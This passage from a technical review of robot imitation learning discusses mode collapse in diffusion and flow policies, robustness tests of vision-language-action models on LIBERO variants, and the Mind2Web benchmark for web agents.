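The flow policies learned only one action for each observation, even though people had demonstrated several solutions. Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. An observation may consist of dozens of numbers or a whole image, so two demonstrations almost never contain exactly the same one. Each recorded observation therefore comes with a single action, and a policy can fit the data by switching abruptly between solutions as the observation changes slightly.

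Such a policy can still look varied. In 1,000 rollouts of Relay Kitchen, regression policies operated the objects in about as many different orders as flow policies did. The differences in order came from what the policies observed.

Chew Chia and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial task in which any of four ranges of action is correct. They kept the dataset at 1,000 observation-action pairs and varied the number of actions recorded for each observation. With one action per observation, a diffusion policy learned to repeat that action, and its conditional behaviour entropy was 0. Drawing 100 samples from this policy instead of 10 uncovered almost no more solutions. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, the entropy was 1. The repetition also disappeared when the dataset grew to 100,000 pairs, even with one action per observation, apparently because the policy could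 learn from neighbouring observations.

### Ten policies that each picked a side

Zhang and colleagues found a collapse that sparse data doesn't easily explain. They started Push-T with the T turned 180° from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, so the two directions had exactly equal weight. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in random seed and ran each one 50 times.

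On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The preferred direction differed between seeds, so the shape of the task did not favour either one. Pooling the rollouts of all ten policies would hide the collapse, because both directions would appear in the total.

Chi and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2023, when their diffusion policy went around each side of the T about equally often. The starting positions and training details differ, so the later result isn't strictly a failed replication, but it shows that one picture of varied rollouts is weak evidence about diffusion policies in general.

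To locate the fault, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an exact calculation based on the demonstrated action sequences for the same observation. Starting from 256 random noise samples, this calculation produced both directions in roughly equal numbers. Its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated sequences, compared with an average of 2.6 for the trained networks. Diffusion can therefore represent both solutions, and the data contained both, but the networks had not learned to separate them.

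The proposed cause lies in the early, noisy steps. In the earlier example, half the demonstrators chose −1 and half chose +1. With heavy noise (σ = 2), the correct estimate is about −0.12 for a noisy value of −0.5 and +0.12 for a value of +0.5. If the network's estimates are all too high by 0.2, they become +0.08 and +0.32, so both values drift towards +1, and later steps turn the drift into a firm choice. When Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input from one solution towards the other, the trained networks' predictions changed by only 5.6% as much as they should have.

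This seems to conflict with Chew Chia and colleagues' result, in which 100 recorded actions for the same observation were enough to preserve all four solutions. They trained for five million steps on 1,000 pairs, which may have taught the network those small differences more accurately, but neither team tried the other's task.

### Matching noise to actions

Ordinary diffusion training adds randomly chosen noise to each recorded action sequence. Zhang and colleagues instead match the two within each batch. They draw one noise sample per sequence and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance:

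$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i \left\|\tilde a_i-\varepsilon_{\pi(i)}\right\|.$$

Here ã is an action sequence rescaled to the same range as the noise, ε is a noise sample, and π is a way of pairing them (not a policy). If the actions are −1 and +1 and the noise samples are 0.3 and −0.8, pairing −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.3 gives a total distance of 0.9, compared with 3.1 for the other pairing. With the shorter pairing, the network mostly receives negative noise with negative actions, so the noise indicates which solution to produce. Nobody has to label the solutions or say how many there are, and the policy acts as usual after training.

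On Push-T, matching from the beginning lowered coverage of the target from 95% to 90%, and starting too late allowed more of the collapse to happen. The team therefore starts matching when the policy first scores 60%, provided that every solution still appears in its rollouts.

| Task | Solutions | Most common solution, ordinary → matched | Score, ordinary → matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 98% → 65% | 95% → 95% |
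| Stack Blocks | 2 | 97% → 80% | 97% → 97% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 96% → 67% | 100% → 98% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 38% → 30% | 100% → 93% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 58% → 44% | 87% → 73% |
| Fruit-to-Plate, real robot | 2 | 100% → 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Can-to-Bin, real robot | 2 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 90% |

The score on Push-T is the share of the target covered, and on the other tasks it is the success rate. Over 50 rollouts, a perfectly even policy would still favour one direction by chance, with an average of about 56% of rollouts going that way, so 65% on Push-T is fairly close to balanced. On each of the four-solution tasks, ordinary training lost one solution completely and matching restored it.

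The restored solution in Rotate QR Code worked in only 40% of attempts, which accounts for much of the fall in overall success. The real-robot results come from one trained policy per method and few rollouts, so the drops there are uncertain. Still, matching never clearly raised a score. All the solutions stayed possible during these tests, so being able to perform a second one could not help a policy.

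### Why did D3IL's policies stay varied?

On D3IL, the transformer diffusion policy DDPM-GPT had an entropy of 0.90 on Avoiding, 0.66 on Aligning and 0.86 on Pushing. The entropy of Zhang and colleagues' ten Push-T policies averages about 0.1. Several differences between the experiments might explain the contrast.

The number of solutions can't do so alone, because Aligning, like Push-T, has only two. A fixed starting state can't either, because D3IL's entropies also compare rollouts from the same start.

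How often a policy samples is a better candidate explanation for the variety in its rollouts. DDPM-GPT draws new noise for every action. Near a fork, a few random variations can move the arm to one side, after which the observation determines the route. Rollouts could vary in this way even if the policy never had two distinct actions available for the same observation. Diffusion Policy usually executes eight actions per draw, so it introduces these random variations less often. DDPM-ACT's rollouts still varied with chunks of three actions, but longer chunks might remove the variety.

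Training length may also matter. Zhang and colleagues saw policies concentrate on fewer solutions as training went on. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) report in *MARS Policy* that flow policies drift towards one solution when data are sparse or training runs too long. D3IL's figures come from the checkpoints with the lowest held-out loss. These may predate any such collapse, since the same selection rule usually picked early checkpoints in robomimic.

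The data differ too. All 96 demonstrations of Avoiding begin from the same place, which gives the policy many recorded actions for nearly the same observation. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this task in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, using 1,000 motion-planner demonstrations and chunks of four actions. Their diffusion policy could reliably use 20 of the 24 routes, but its entropy was 0.63, well below D3IL's figures. They changed several things at once, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

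No one has directly tested any of these explanations. One test would be to retrain D3IL's policies with longer chunks and record their entropy throughout training. Sampling many actions at a single fork, as Pan and colleagues did, would also help show whether the policy has two distinct actions there or one noisy one.

### What variety is good for

When a task doesn't change, a policy can lose variety without succeeding less often. Longhini and colleagues used four standard reinforcement learning methods to improve their Avoiding policy. Success rose from 94% to between 98% and 100%, while the number of reliable routes fell from 20 to between one and six, probably because the training favoured the shorter ones.

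Their remedy rewards the policy for remaining varied. Each rollout gets a random code *z*, which influences the noise fed to the policy, and a classifier *q* tries to guess the code from the states *s* that the robot visits. The policy's reward is

$$r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right),$$

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code and λ sets the size of the bonus. With four equally likely codes, the bracket is zero if the classifier can only guess, and 1.28 if it gives the right code a probability of 0.9. The policy therefore earns more when different codes lead to visibly different behaviour. On Avoiding, this kept between seven and ten routes, with success between 94% and 100%. It protected variety but did not make the policy more successful.

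Variety does help when a separate process chooses among the policy's suggestions. Chew Chia and colleagues simulated a robot unloading four boxes from a truck, with a program as the demonstrator. For one dataset, they paused the simulation at random moments and had the program generate ten different continuations from the same state. An ordinary dataset of the same size had one continuation per moment. Each policy then proposed several actions, and a simulator picked the best. The policy trained on ten continuations succeeded more often and worked faster, even when the ordinary policy could propose ten times as many actions. Adding random noise to the ordinary policy nearly matched the success rate in this search, but the robot worked more slowly.

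This is good evidence that demonstrated alternatives can be useful, but the gain depended on trying the proposals in a simulator first. Collecting the varied dataset also took about 30 times as much computing. To record such data from a person, someone would have to return the scene to exactly the same state each time, which is much harder in a kitchen than in a simulator.

*MARS Policy* takes a middle position, arguing that a policy needs randomness only where there is a choice to make. The policy starts each action from a mixture of random noise and the robot's recent movements. A small network sets the proportions, adding more noise where similar recent movements were followed by different actions in the demonstrations. On four real tasks, such as picking up a cup by its rim or its handle, the policy still used both solutions and took about 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 28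 for flow matching.

The same experiments show a limit to Pan and colleagues' result. On tasks that required choosing between different solutions, a deterministic policy was erratic, and in a navigation task with four gaps it often got stuck near an obstacle. Regression may do well on the standard benchmarks partly because their robots rarely have to choose between equally good actions. Neither result shows what happens when a familiar solution stops working.

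### Blocking the preferred solution

The direct way to find out is to identify the solution a policy usually uses, make that solution impossible, and see whether the robot uses another one. In this test, the alternative is in the training data, whereas the stricter test suggested for D3IL would leave open only a route that nobody had demonstrated.

Part of the outcome follows from arithmetic. Suppose a policy knows two solutions, uses its favourite in a share *p* of rollouts, carries out either one perfectly, and takes no notice of the obstacle. If the experimenter blocks the favourite, the success rate is 1 − *p*. With the Push-T shares, that would be 2% after ordinary training and 35% after noise matching. But if the experimenter blocks one of the two solutions at random, the expected success rate is

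$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12 p=\tfrac12$$

for every value of *p*. On a single attempt, variety alone brings no average gain. It brings one when the robot can try again. With three independent attempts, an evenly split policy succeeds 87.5% of the time, while a policy with only one solution still succeeds 50% of the time.

A useful test would therefore have to separate having an alternative from noticing that it is needed:

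1. Train a varied policy and a single-solution policy on the same demonstrations, and check that they succeed equally often with nothing blocked.
2. Find the favourite solution of each trained network separately, since it can change with the random seed.
3. Block the favourite with an object. In control rollouts, put the same object where it blocks nothing, in case its unfamiliar appearance is what confuses the policy.
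4. Score first attempts and retries separately.

The closest published result comes from reinforcement learning. *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes by several routes, then blocked some of them with random obstacles. If the robot stood still for ten time steps, a simple planner switched it to another route. It succeeded much more often than robots trained by other methods, which tended to stay stuck at the obstacle. However, the planner triggered the switch, and the robot had learned its routes by trial and error rather than from human demonstrations.

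Two other designs start from demonstrations. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023), the demonstrations came from trained policies that passed a box 0.2 metres high by going around either side or climbing over it. The test then used boxes 0.3 and 0.6 metres high. The paper warns that a single policy copied from such varied demonstrations may not be robust to this change, and it extracts several policies instead. *BayesFP* (2026) uses 20 demonstrations of putting a toy into a mug, half with the left mug and half with the right, and then forbids the area around the left mug. But the robot is also told to use the right mug, and a penalty for entering the forbidden area steers its sampling. The test therefore measures whether a program can suppress one known solution, rather than whether the policy switches unprompted.

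Such a test should also include regression policies. On Relay Kitchen, small differences in observation were enough to make them choose a different order. An obstacle also changes what the policy observes, so blocking a route might make a regression policy take another demonstrated route, even though it can output only one action at a time.

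## Near-perfect scores and memorised scenes: LIBERO since 2023

Blocking a demonstrated route tests whether a robot can cope with a change to a familiar scene. Since 2025, several groups have tested other changes, such as moving the camera, swapping two objects or rewording the instruction. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the best policies now succeed in over 99% of rollouts.

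### A benchmark for learning tasks in sequence

LIBERO began with a different purpose. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another, loses access to the earlier data each time, and may forget an old task while learning a new one. They built 130 tasks for a simulated arm, and human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each with a SpaceMouse. The tasks form four suites:

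- Spatial (10 tasks): put a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its position, for example next to the cookie box.
- Object (10 tasks): put a grocery item, such as the salad dressing, in a basket. Each task has a different item.
- Goal (10 tasks): the objects and their arrangement are the same in every task, and only the goal differs, such as putting the bowl on top of the cabinet or turning on the stove.
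- LIBERO-100 (100 tasks): a mixture, including ten longer tasks that researchers usually test separately as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

In an early experiment that anticipated later problems, Liu and colleagues gave some policies the instruction for each long task, encoded by a language model, and others only a label such as "Task 5". They found no significant difference. They suspected that the encoded sentences merely helped the policy tell the tasks apart, which is all it needs when every task has one fixed sentence.

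### How LIBERO became a test for VLAs

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a network already trained to relate images and text. Developers add a component that outputs actions, usually train the whole model on recordings from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target tasks. OpenVLA, an early open model, turns movements into discrete symbols and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. π0 and its successor π0.5 pass features from the vision-language network to a second network, which generates a chunk of actions by flow matching. Developers hope that a model already trained to recognise ketchup will need fewer demonstrations involving it, and will correctly interpret instructions that no demonstrator followed.

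VLA researchers kept LIBERO's tasks and dropped the lifelong learning. They usually fine-tune a model on the 2,000 demonstrations of the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites, then run it 50 times on each of the same 40 tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, call LIBERO the most widely adopted evaluation for VLAs, and they object to this procedure. They describe a task by its instruction *l*, its visual surroundings *W*, its objects *O*, their starting positions *R*₀ and its goal *G*. For a test task, marked with a prime,

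$$l'=l,\quad W'=W,\quad O'=O,\quad G'=G,\quad R_0'\approx R_0.$$

Only the starting positions change, and by so little that a person could hardly see the difference between the two images. This is the weakest form of generalisation to new starting positions.

The scores have also become too close to rank models. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% for the model of the same name and lists more than a dozen others between 97% and 99.3%. Over 2,000 rollouts, 98.6% and 99.4% differ by 16 successes, and the 95% interval around the lower score is roughly half a percentage point either way.

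### LIBERO-Plus: seven changes to the same tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models that had trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and changed one thing at a time:

- Camera: the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot: the arm starts in a different pose.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction, for example by adding irrelevant chat or describing an object instead of naming it.
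- Light: its colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls or the table get a new texture.
- Noise: the images become blurred or distorted.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object moves.

These are the success rates, in percent, for six of the ten:

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
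| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

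Moving the camera lowered success by an average of 62 percentage points across all ten models, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by an average of 60. Compounding error may account for some of the second drop, since the arm begins away from the demonstrated path.

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning method, coped much better with a moved outside camera when it also had a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view stays the same when the outside camera moves. Fei and colleagues tested the wrist camera's importance by blacking out images. Success fell to almost zero with both cameras black, but with only the outside camera black, the three models tested still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. The wrist view may be enough because the objects are nearly always where they were in the demonstrations, so the arm can move to the usual place and use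 the close-up view for the last few centimetres.

In the layout tests, extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the models, including π0, but moving the target object lowered success a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually stands rather than what it is.

### Faulty sensors and late commands

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what the robot sees. *LIBERO-MOR*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), also corrupts the robot's readings of its own position and interferes with its commands. It has 22 kinds of change at three strengths, and the team tested seven VLAs on 13,200 altered rollouts each. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on unaltered tasks and from 40% to 63% on altered ones.

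Covering part of the camera's view lowered success the most, with models keeping on average a third of their usual success rate. They kept 39% when the reported gripper position contained errors and 48% when commands were delayed. Under strong motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 kept almost none of their usual success. TBD-VLA, another of the seven models, kept about 68% whether the blur was mild, medium or strong. If blur alone caused TBD-VLA's drop, stronger blur should have caused a larger one, so some other difference between the altered and unaltered runs may have contributed.

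Ten of the 22 changes affect the camera images, and the overall score counts all changes equally, so it depends heavily on vision. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of unaltered rollouts but averaged 57% and 50%, respectively, on the altered ones.

### Do VLAs use the instruction?

Rewording the instruction in LIBERO-Plus lowered scores by an average of 25 points, less than almost any other change. Fei and colleagues suspected this was because the models hardly used the instruction, and they ran two tests to check.

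In the first, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with instructions. Each Object task has its own arrangement of groceries, so the image alone probably reveals the task. Success fell significantly only on the long tasks. The lack of a significant drop on the Goal suite is hard to explain, because its ten tasks all share one arrangement and a policy without an instruction should have no way to tell them apart.

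The second test used the same scene but changed the target. The instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", and the robot had to fetch the sauce to succeed. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the recordings showed robots still carrying out the original task.

The paper's conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions is too strong. A policy that ignored the text would do equally well with any wording, but π0 lost 33 points when the wording changed. Chen and colleagues also tried adding distracting content to the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, which had performed well on the Object suite with no instruction, kept only 0.4% of its usual success. It evidently responds to the text, but doesn't reliably select the right object. Liu and colleagues suspected in 2023 that models use the sentence as a label. This could explain both results, since a label that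 matches no known task could make the robot move unpredictably.

A stricter test gives a model different instructions for the same starting image, identical to the pixel. Liang and colleagues built one, RoboTwin-Instr, on a different set of simulated tasks. CogACT2 always chose correctly between pressing and lifting a stapler. When told to stack three coloured blocks in one of six orders, it succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts, and the best of the other eight models succeeded in 14.2%. CogACT2 succeeds about 92% of the time on the ordinary version of the stacking task. A robot that stacked equally well but always used the same order would succeed about 15% of the time, so the models may well be using one order whatever the instruction.

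### Two changes at once

Because a real kitchen may have both dim light and a badly placed camera, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes drawn from six kinds, with 2,000 rollouts in each condition. They left out reworded instructions because the policy's weak use of language made those scores hard to interpret.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of the four. Their measure, the compositionality gap, is

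$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S}=\frac{s_{00}\,s_{11}-s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

The gap is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of rollouts normally, 60% with a moved camera and 77% with noisy images. If the two effects multiplied, it would succeed in 0.60 × 0.77 / 0.97, or 48%, of rollouts with both changes. If it actually succeeds in 40%, the gap is −0.01. The value is small because of the division by S², even though the success rate is eight points lower than expected.

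The gaps for OpenVLA-OFT were consistently negative, so pairs of changes did more harm than their separate effects would predict. Fei and colleagues attribute this to features that the network has not learned to separate. A simpler possibility is that the errors add up. If a grasp tolerates an error of two centimetres and each change adds one and a half, the policy succeeds with either change alone but fails with both. In either case, success rates for single changes overestimate how well a policy will do when several things change at once.

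### LIBERO-PRO: the bottle that wasn't there

Zhou and colleagues began with examples of individual failures. In one LIBERO task, the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle entirely, the robot reached for the usual spot and grasped air. When they changed the instruction to "xxx" or random letters, it still fetched the salad dressing.

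They also tested whether a model could combine two tasks it already knew. It could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do one and then the other. These examples are illustrations, not measurements, but the empty grasp is especially revealing because it wouldn't make sense under any reading of the instruction.

The benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. The position test swaps the positions of objects. The task test keeps a known scene but asks for something else, such as a different object. OpenVLA and π0 scored at or near zero on both tests. π0.5 did somewhat better on the position test, with 38% on the Goal suite and less on the others, but it also scored near zero on the task test. All three models usually stayed above 80% when the objects' appearance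 or the instruction's wording changed.

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO, although it solves none of the position or task tests. The average hides this failure because a robot that repeats its usual movements will often succeed when a bottle is repainted or a request is reworded.

### Right answer, wrong instruction

The scores of zero for changed tasks are less reliable than those for changed positions. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, while LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside the file. The usual test scripts therefore give the policy the old instruction and score it on the new goal. A policy that correctly followed an instruction to fetch the soup would fail because the new goal was to fetch the sauce. The same fault would make the test with reworded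 instructions identical to the ordinary one.

They could not determine which published scores it affected. One indication of its size is a separate rerun of π0.5, posted in a discussion thread, in which success on changed tasks was 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Two papers from November 2026 support the higher figure for π0.5. Liang and colleagues list 25.3%, and Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) report 26.0% in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*. Gökmen and colleagues also report 21.1% for π0, which had scored zero. The early claim of total failure on new tasks was therefore probably wrong for these two models, although they still fail about three times out of four.

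Position scores don't have this problem, because the instruction stays the same. The published average for π0.5 was 21%, and its average in the later tests was between 27% and 28%.

### Scores at the end of 2026

Most models initially did poorly on LIBERO-Plus, a fixed set of 10,030 altered tasks, but the best now score above 90%. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a total of 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5. That lead depends on how the total weights the seven kinds of change, since a plain average of the seven scores gives 83.4% for the new policy and 86.5% for π0.5. In November, Liang and colleagues reported 94.6% for CogACT2 and listed two other recent models above 92%.

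Several differences in procedure make scores hard to compare:

- Some teams train on altered scenes. With 20,000 additional demonstrations of altered tasks, Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. The public leaderboard keeps such models separate.
- Some test only a sample. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 of the tasks with one rollout each, which at 85% success leaves a margin of about 1.8 points either way.
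- The mix of difficulty matters. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80.4% on the easiest of the benchmark's five levels and 53.3% on the hardest.
- The same model can score very differently in another team's hands. A rerun of π0 listed in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 61.0% of rollouts with a moved camera and 40.8% with a changed starting pose. On the same benchmark, Fei and colleagues had found 13.8% and 6.0%.

The last difference is larger than most improvements that papers claim for new methods. The most quoted result from LIBERO-Plus, π0's fall from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6%, therefore partly reflects one particular set-up.

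LIBERO-PRO remains much harder. These are average success rates over its four suites, in percent:

| Policy and source | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | Changed positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, public leaderboard | 96 | 96 | 21 | 1 |
| π0.5, Liang and colleagues | 85.4 | 95.5 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| π0.5, Gökmen and colleagues | 86.5 | 96.4 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| CogACT2 | 87.7 | 98.9 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
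| RageVLA, smaller version | 72 | 93 | 59 | 52 |

CogACT2 leads the comparison in its own paper, which leaves out RageVLA, a model that appeared in the same month. RageVLA does much better than CogACT2 when positions or tasks change and worse when objects look different. RageVLA's results come from a single training run.

CogACT2 can score 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and only about 33% on LIBERO-PRO because the two benchmarks test different things. LIBERO-Plus changes how a scene looks and how the instruction is worded, but keeps the goal the same. If the task is to fetch the soup, the robot must still fetch the soup, and the same description usually still identifies it even after a layout change. A policy can therefore do well with a fixed routine for each task, provided it can carry out that routine under odd lighting or from a new starting pose. LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests require a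 different routine.

### What did the policies memorise?

Zhou and colleagues describe the models' success as rote memorisation of action sequences and layouts. But the evidence is against the models literally replaying recorded actions. Replay wouldn't need camera images, and the models in Fei and colleagues' test failed almost completely without them.

How far an object can move before a policy misses it gives a better idea. Zhou and colleagues had measured this in unexplained units, which Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the task files: OpenVLA and π0 fail beyond about 14 cm and π0.5 beyond about 28 cm. They then moved the target on the Object suite in one direction and ran π0.5 and their own RageVLA 200 times at each distance:

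| Distance moved | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm | 35 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 59.5% | 39.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| RageVLA | 98.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 86.5% | 44.5% |

At a displacement of 35 cm, half the rollouts are impossible because the object is out of the arm's reach. At 7 cm, a robot repeating a fixed movement would close its gripper well to one side of the object, but π0.5 still succeeded in 91% of rollouts. It seems to have memorised roughly where to go, but it can evidently correct its aim around a familiar place.

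Nothing in the training data discouraged policies from memorising object positions. All 50 demonstrations of a LIBERO task have almost the same layout, so "fetch the soup" and "fetch the thing at that spot" fit them equally well. MAGICAL's designers encountered the same ambiguity in 2020, and it resembles causal confusion. Singh and Kanjilal argue that training on such data does not push a policy of any size to distinguish an object from its usual place.

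They tested this by training RageVLA on rearranged data. A program cut the human demonstrations into phases such as approaching and grasping, kept the gripper's movement relative to the object, and replayed it with the objects in new places and at new angles. RageVLA trained only on the 132,610 versions that still completed the task in simulation. A separate detector also gives the policy a list of visible objects and their positions.

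The resulting policy handles moved objects far better than π0.5, with 0.21 billion parameters compared with over 3 billion. It does use the positions in its list, since success on the ordinary Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when Singh and Kanjilal shuffled them and left the camera images correct.

On a narrower reading, therefore, many of these failures reflect gaps in the demonstrations rather than an inability of such policies to learn about position. But RageVLA changed both the data and the object list, and nobody has measured their effects separately. Its detector recognises only LIBERO's own objects and learned from labels supplied by the simulator. Even with rearranged data, the policy still fails about two-thirds of the position tests and four-fifths of the task tests on the Goal suite.

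The test can be passed. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, a system in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task. It does well on both changed positions and changed tasks, although it also receives depth measurements and outlines of the objects. A person would have no trouble either. A VLA's earlier training on images and text was supposed to teach it that soup is the same object wherever it stands, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO the model mostly fails to apply this.

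### Pointing a frozen policy at the right object

A policy that reaches for the wrong object may still be able to pick up the right one. Gökmen and colleagues tested this by specifying where the gripper should go and using a program to adjust π0.5's actions accordingly, without training π0.5 further.

At every step of flow matching, their method changes the network's internal representation *h* of the action chunk:

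$$h \leftarrow h+\sum_{k=1}^{64}\alpha_k b_k.$$

Each *b* is a direction of change and each α sets its strength. The program learns the 64 directions beforehand from existing demonstrations. It looks for directions that each affect the policy's predictions consistently across scenes but differently from the others, then measures how each one moves the gripper. During a rollout, it sets the strengths so that the predicted movement ends closer to the target. The target can come from a person clicking on the image or from a vision-language model, but for the benchmark it came from the simulator, which has the exact positions.

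With this help, π0.5's success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 26.6% to 45.6% for changed positions and from 26.0% to 52.1% for changed tasks. In one scene, the unassisted policy took the wrong object in all 32 attempts, and the assisted one took the right object in 26. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counting as half.

The help also lowered success on some tests, from 86.5% to 73.2% with restyled objects and from 96.4% to 84.1% with reworded instructions. On those tests the policy's learned movements were usually right already, and steering it, even towards a correct target, disturbed movements that would have worked.

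Gökmen and colleagues conclude that policies have more skill than their default behaviour shows. They support this with a proof that their method can't produce any action to which the original policy gave zero probability. That guarantee is weak, because a flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives almost every movement some tiny probability. Their more convincing evidence is a simpler comparison on 62 LIBERO tasks that π0.5 mostly fails and that were not in its fine-tuning data. Searching for better starting noise, without changing the policy, raised success from 4.6% to 15.6%, so the unmodified network could already produce some of the movements it needed. The search took almost ten seconds per decision, compared with half a second for their own method, which reached 19.9%.

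The policy's own way of approaching an object and avoiding others also contributes to performance. When a simple controller moved the gripper straight towards the target and π0.5 took over for the last 8 cm, the average on LIBERO-PRO was 36.6%, compared with 58.9% for π0.5 alone.

"Hidden skill" here means skill at reaching, grasping and placing. LIBERO-PRO's task test measures whether a model can work out which object the instruction refers to and where it is. The target supplies this information, so the improved scores are no evidence that π0.5 can work it out. Even with the exact position supplied, π0.5 failed in about half the rollouts with changed positions or tasks. The method steers only the gripper's position, and some of those failures may come from grasps at angles that π0.5 never learned.

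## Human demonstrations on websites and phones, since 2023

Policies trained on LIBERO could memorise where the soup is because all 50 demonstrations of a task show nearly the same scene. Datasets for websites and phone apps can instead contain a single demonstration of each of several thousand tasks, spread over hundreds of sites or apps. The policy is usually a language model that reads the page or screen and decides what to click or type. Researchers use the word "agent" for the policy together with the software that carries out its actions.

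### Mind2Web: new tasks, new websites, new domains

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, recorded people doing 2,350 tasks on 137 websites popular in the US. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, proposed the tasks. Each description states a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, without listing the steps. Recording had four stages:

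1. The worker explored the site, practised the task and closed any pop-up windows. The tool did not record this part.
2. Starting again from the home page, the worker clicked on an element, such as a button or a text box. The tool highlighted the element but blocked the click.
3. In a separate window, the worker chose an operation, such as clicking, typing or picking from a menu. The tool carried it out and saved the page, the element and the operation.
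4. Deng and colleagues checked every recording. They rejected 61 of the 2,411 tasks and deleted unnecessary steps from 187 of the rest.

The average demonstration has 7.3 actions. Practice and deletion make the labels clean but remove the mistakes and recoveries that would help a policy limit compounding error.

Evaluation is offline. At each step, the policy receives the task, the recorded page and the person's earlier actions, and predicts the next action. A step counts as correct if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task counts only if every step does. After training on 1,009 tasks, the best policy had these results:

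| Test | Tasks | What is new | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 252 | The task, on a website seen in training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-Website | 177 | The website, though training covered others in the same domain | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-Domain | 912 | The website and its whole domain (information or services) | 39.6% | 2.9% |

The first test isolates the task, because the policy was trained on the same site's menus and forms. Scores fall by about 13 points in the second test, where the site is unfamiliar, and by roughly zero more in the third, where the subject is unfamiliar too. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from differences in how websites work, not in what they are about.

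That reading depends on the three sets of tasks being equally hard. As a rough check, GPT-3.5, a general language model given only three examples, got 17.4%, 16.2% and 18.6% of steps right, so the sets look similar in difficulty. But GPT-4's score, on 50 tasks from each set, fell from 36.2% to 30.1% and 26.4%, so some of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than novelty.

The policy's design also limited its scores. Web pages in the dataset have over 1,000 elements on average, so a small network first picked the 50 most promising and a larger one chose among them. The right element was missing from those 50 in 11% to 15% of steps.

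### AndroidControl: two levels of instruction

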